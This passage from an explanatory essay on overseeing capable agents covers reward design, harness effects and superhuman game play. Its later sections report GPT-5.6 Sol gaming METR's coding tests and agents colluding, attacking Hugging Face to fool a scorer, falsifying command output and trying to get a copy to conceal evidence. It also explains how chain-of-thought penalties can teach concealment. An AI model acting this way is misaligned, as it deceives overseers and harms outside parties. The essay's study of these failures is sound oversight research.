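In KeyCorridor, the revised reward was much better than the human one, but it was compared with only one human design, which succeeded less than a third of the time. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

Some first attempts failed because of common mistakes in the reward. One reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and completed only about 5% of games. Other rewards used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions or relied on information the environment did not provide.

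The diagnosis contributed less than it might appear from the table, because the model's revision instructions also included a list of common mistakes written by people. When the researchers gave the model only the success rate and average reward, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but no specific warnings, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. Most of the benefit in KeyCorridor therefore came from general advice people had written in advance.

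The researchers then gave three language models this advice and a complete description of the interface before their first attempt. Revision still seemed to help in some cases. With Claude Opus 5, success in KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, though with Haiku it fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several at once. Another method, which generated several rewards and kept improving the best one, did slightly better on average with the same number of training games and requests to the model, but this difference was not significant either.

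A warning can also lead the language model to make a good reward worse. The researchers tried the same checks on simulated robots that had to run, a task with a continuous score and no definition of success. The software recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran, and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward. One robot scored 882 after longer training with the original reward, compared with 525 after these revisions.

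### Programs that find weaknesses and build tasks

Designing training environments also takes human time, partly because the designer has to keep the tasks challenging but possible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) automated this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, uses one program to build mazes and two agents to solve them. The builder's reward is

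regret = return of the second agent − return of the agent in training

If the second agent earns 0.8 in a maze and the agent in training earns 0.3, the builder receives the difference, 0.5. If the builder seals off the goal, both agents earn 0, so the builder also receives 0. The builder is therefore rewarded for mazes that can be solved, but not yet by the agent in training. A builder rewarded only for making the agent fail would have no incentive to keep the maze solvable.

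Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar, complicated mazes than agents trained in randomly generated ones. People still chose the grid size, the reward for reaching the goal, and the kinds of objects the builder could place. The builder could therefore find difficult arrangements of walls but couldn't add new kinds of obstacles, such as locked doors.

Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMentor*, apply a similar idea to language models that use software tools. They train one model, the mentor, to find another model's recurring weaknesses. The mentor explores the tools and proposes tasks, which both a stronger reference model and the model under study attempt. If their scores are s_M and s_E, the mentor's reward for a task is

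δ = max(0, s_M − s_E)

The mentor then writes advice for the task with the largest gap. The system keeps the advice only if it raises the weaker model's score on that task by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This improved performance by an average of 44.2% across three models and two sets of tasks, compared with working without advice. One model's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, rose from 30.0% to 41.0%. Advice from the same mentor model without this training raised it only to 34.0%, so learning to diagnose helped. The researchers used no human-labelled examples, but they chose the tools, the thresholds and the reference model. The system will probably overlook a weakness that the reference model shares, because the two scores will be about the same.

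*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with tasks that people have already built. A language model studies another agent's attempts, identifies a weakness, modifies the task, and tests whether the new version is challenging but still possible. In one example, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. The software can hide the mug in a drawer if the agent is poor at searching, or wash it in advance if the agent struggles with the whole task. The original program for checking success stays in place.

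The researchers compared agents trained by reinforcement learning on these modified tasks with agents trained the same way on the human-built originals. In ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, training on the modified tasks raised success on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9% but slightly lowered it on unfamiliar types, from 89.6% to 88.8%. The largest gain, 9.0 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks, came from a different experiment in which the agent kept written lessons from its practice instead of updating its network. These results suggest that software can usefully adapt human-designed tasks, but the gains in reinforcement learning are modest and the paper gives no range of results across training runs.

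Automatic diagnosis may still rely on human-written rules. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of checks to classify an agent's mistakes, such as calling a tool when none is needed. During training, the software gives the agent hints about its common mistakes and changes how much the agent learns from each attempt. One agent trained this way completed 40.25% of test tasks, compared with 30.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning, although the researchers trained each version only once. A person who reviewed 60 of the classifications agreed with 57. The checks work well here because software can compare each tool call with its required format and result.

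### How much the harness contributes

When a language model plays a game, people may contribute a great deal through its harness without changing the model or giving it a reward. Someone who compares two models in different harnesses is therefore also comparing how people designed those harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier steps.

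The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies. The higher score shows what the model can do with a harness suited to it. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not work out many of the games, even though better management of its earlier steps was enough to close almost the entire gap.

A harness can also supply information about a particular game. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Pokémon Red, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The model had trouble using the screen images, so the harness read the game's memory and described the surroundings in text. It also kept a map of the places the model had visited and offered tools for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. These tools were copies of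 Gemini with specialised instructions.

The first complete run took 813 hours, during which Zhang continued to revise the harness. A second run with a finished harness took 406.5 hours. This suggests that the revisions helped, but two runs are too few to measure how much, because the time also depends on chance events in the game. To measure the harness's contribution, a developer would have to run the same model several times with and without each tool.

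Gemini went much further than Pleines and colleagues' Pokémon Red agent, but with no less human input. The model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which probably included guides to Pokémon, and Zhang then gave it a map and tools.

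## Overseeing agents that are more capable than their observers

Anyone who knows Pokémon can see when an agent is stuck and guess which tool might help it. Developers of other agents relied on similar knowledge. OpenAI's team knew that strong Dota players kill Roshan, and a retired driver told Sony AI's researchers which situations decide races. When an agent plays better than everyone who watches it, its observers no longer know what it should have done. They may mistake a skill for a fault and train the agent out of it, with no reliable test to reveal the error.

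### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and experts first thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players have studied the move ever since. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo's most surprising moves "upended hundreds of years of wisdom".

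An observer looking for faults during that game could reasonably have counted move 37 as one. An observer could also make the opposite mistake and trust a bad move, since KataGo formed its losing rings while its estimated chance of winning was close to 100%. A strange move by a superhuman program may therefore be a discovery or a blunder, and an observer can't tell which from the program's strength or its estimated chance of winning.

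AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo might have won without it. A better test would restart the game many times from the same position, playing move 37 in half of the games and the expected move in the other half. But the result would depend on who finishes the games. Human players may be too weak to use any advantage the move creates, and if AlphaGo plays both sides, the test may miss its errors, just as self-play missed KataGo's.

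An observer can find faults in a stronger agent. The program that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, but its wins proved that it had found a real weakness in KataGo. That kind of proof requires a task with a clear winner.

Prediction also becomes a harder test of understanding. Someone who could predict every move AlphaGo made could play as well as AlphaGo. Observers can still predict that it will win, and perhaps what kind of position it will aim for, but they can't expect to foresee its best moves. Andrulis and colleagues point out that researchers who judge an explanation by whether it makes an agent predictable assume that an expert understands the problem and can easily recognise the right action. They also doubt that a simplified model of an agent, such as a decision tree, would preserve a superhuman strategy.

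Andrulis and colleagues expect two further difficulties outside games. A decisive action may look harmful for a long time before its benefits appear, and often nobody can test a strategy in practice before relying on it. They conclude that experts need explanations in their own field's terms, including forecasts of what will follow, answers to "what if" questions, and warnings when a situation is unlike those the agent has learned from. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it does not show whether such explanations would have helped anyone judge move 37.

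### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another approach is to teach the observers some of what the agent knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that do not appear in human games, then tried to teach those concepts to four leading grandmasters.

Instead of starting with a known concept, as a probe does, Schut and colleagues started with AlphaZero's choices. In its search, AlphaZero prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separates the two:

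v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and a rejected line. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it made White's pieces more active, a direction for active pieces should score higher throughout that line than throughout the rejected one. If AlphaZero preferred the line because it prevented something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured directions that use only a few of the network's numbers, and compared each preferred line with several rejected ones to reduce the risk of finding a meaningless pattern.

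To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways. The first filter checked whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games described it better than its activity in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

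The grandmasters first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which gives the last column:

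| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and only then to e3. The seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what it provoked. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in the first round, then two of the four new ones.

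All four players improved, but the numbers are small and Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that AlphaZero likes surprising moves. The researchers ruled out a similar explanation for the student network's improvement by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. They could have run a similar check on the players by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. However, the scores may miss some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then chose another.

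The study is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that experts can learn to understand moves they would not have found. But Schut and colleagues treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess, where its results demonstrate its strength. They note that the truth is much harder to check at the frontiers of science or medicine. Neither of their filters tests whether a concept is sound, so the same procedure could teach people a program's mistaken concepts as efficiently as its best ones.

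### Three measurements of the same model

Schut and colleagues needed puzzles because AlphaZero, unlike agents built on language models, cannot put its ideas into words. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. As it works, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, often called its chain of thought, which observers can read alongside its actions. This text is also a product of training, so it may leave out or misdescribe what led to an action. It is still a rich source of hypotheses, which observers need because they now have to judge what an agent was trying to do even to measure what it can do.

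METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

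GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways around the tasks. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depends on how the cheating counts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
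|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The figures differ so much because they depend on how testers treat cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three as intended, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, or three out of six. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than this length in the first case, longer in the second and equal to it in the third.

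Each way of scoring attempts in which the agent cheated relies on an assumption about the agent. Counting them as failures may underestimate an agent that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting them as successes credits the agent with a skill it may not have. Excluding them would be fair if the agent cheated equally often on all tasks, but METR found that doing so left no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

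According to Transformer, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied.

Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would better test what the model can do. Leaving them open tests what it tends to do, though METR believes this also depends on the exact wording of the instructions. When the CoinRun agent missed a coin, observers also had to work out whether it couldn't reach the coin or tended not to pursue it, but they could see the coin and the agent's path. On a task that would take an expert days, it may take an expert just to recognise that a solution is a cheat.

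### Reconstructing why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

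The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. An observer who saw only their actions might well conclude that they wanted to steal solutions from private datasets. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks had already worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an improperly obtained flag.

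The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not what the agents believed about it would have found the attack pointless. In most of the games researchers use to study agents' goals, the agent has no way to form a false belief about how it will be scored.

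The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read them all in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. To study motives, they selected the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and had the model mark every reason for joining that it could find:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
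|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model chose the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR thinks these two were often hard to separate, because an agent could want the records for reasons other than finding a solution. The investigators also did not have time to check the labels in detail. So although the figure of 97 suggests that interest in the scorer was very common, it does not establish that this interest caused 97 agents to join.

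METR acknowledges weaknesses in using a language model as the analyst. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

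People misread the records too. The investigators first took the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit, with more transcripts, that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. The agents had also falsified the output of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed more skilful ones.

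The most important limitation was that the investigators could not experiment on most of the agents, because about 95% were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Ward and colleagues' test for intentions would give the agents a full description of the scorer and check whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If they stopped, that would be good evidence that they had attacked to learn about the scorer. Without such a test, the investigators know what the agents wrote but can only estimate what would have changed their behaviour.

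Even so, the agents' reasoning narrows down the possible causes. The agents had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Explaining the rule again would probably not have helped that agent. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away a reason to cheat, but the agents might still have been willing to.

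Nobody has yet shown why the agents joined in so readily. One researcher pointed out that they had sometimes been trained to work together, which might explain it, but the investigation did not cover the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

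### How training can spoil the evidence

The agents made elaborate plans to falsify the record of their commands but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR does not know why, but one explanation it considers is that the agents may have learned that scorers ignore written reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

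A developer who penalises an agent for writing down a plan to cheat may teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, cheating succeeds 90% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. A grader reads the agent's reasoning and subtracts 1 if it mentions cheating. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.3 and open cheating earns −0.1, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 0.9. If the agent ever tries this during training, the reward will reinforce it.

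An agent that learns to leave its aims out of its reasoning removes one of the best sources of evidence about them, and its reasoning may look the same as that of an agent that no longer cheats. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the same kind of gap between what people saw and what they wanted.

For this reason, METR finds the obvious misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. OpenAI had not trained the model against its chain of thought, had monitored its use inside the company, and had told METR about incidents. METR argues that if these practices could reveal cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably reveal more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR already has some grounds for this concern, because in one incident that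 OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

If visible faults are reassuring and their absence is worrying, as this argument implies, it is hard to say what would show that a model had improved. Developers could address this by keeping some of the evidence out of training. For example, they could repair the tasks and penalise cheating that shows up in the agent's actions, but use its reasoning only to check the result. If plans to cheat also became rarer in the reasoning, the improvement would be more credible. Probes of the network's activity could provide another check, as long as nobody trained the network to satisfy them.

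This separation is hard to maintain. A developer who keeps changing the training until the monitor reports no problems is selecting for models that pass the monitor, even if no grader sees the reasoning. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its graders do not see a model's reasoning during training, but that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Reasoning can therefore become less useful as evidence even when a developer avoids grading it, which is the most direct way to make it unreliable.

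### How far the comparison with games holds

Observers of a game can check the score, replay the game exactly and restart it whenever they like. A score can mislead, as it did when OpenAI's boat-racing agent circled in a lagoon, but anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing. Open-ended work may have no agreed score, and the people who judge the result may understand it less well than the agent does. ExploitGym did have a score, but working out how to deceive the scorer became the agents' main project.

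Replays are also less dependable with more capable agents. A Dota replay contains the whole game, and the agent can't edit it. But the Hugging Face investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, and most of their transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. The agents had also communicated in several places, which the investigators first had to find.

A developer can restart a programming task in an isolated copy of a computer as often as necessary, change one detail and compare the results, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. But nobody can repeat an attack on a real company under the original conditions. A repeated test may also differ from the real situation in a way that affects the agent's behaviour. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to ordinary use.

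Because of these differences, the warnings from games apply to open-ended work better than the remedies do. Goal misgeneralisation and blind spots like KataGo's do not depend on a game being small or simple, and observers have fewer chances to notice them in open-ended work. Repairing such faults in games, however, took thousands of repeated trials and a reliable way to tell whether the repair had worked.

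Language models also differ from game-playing agents in that they are first trained on human writing, which may make them easier to interpret. Their reasoning uses concepts that people already have words for, whereas Schut and colleagues had to convey AlphaZero's concepts through examples. After six days with the transcripts, METR could offer a plausible account of why hundreds of agents had acted as they did. By contrast, researchers who used probes on OpenAI's Dota agent were still unsure how far ahead it planned.

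But human writing can also make an agent seem more familiar than it is. Participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study saw deliberate thought even in a simple program that produced no text. The agents in the Hugging Face incident described some of their actions as altruistic or a sacrifice. A model trained on human text might use these words regardless of what process led to the action.

Their behaviour is a better test. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their own tasks but gave the others useful information, and METR did not notice agents working only on their own tasks and leaving the shared work to others. This supports the prediction that such agents will help one another even when doing so is somewhat against their own interests. It doesn't show that they help for the reasons a person would, and many of the agents that took the risk believed they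 could no longer complete their own tasks.
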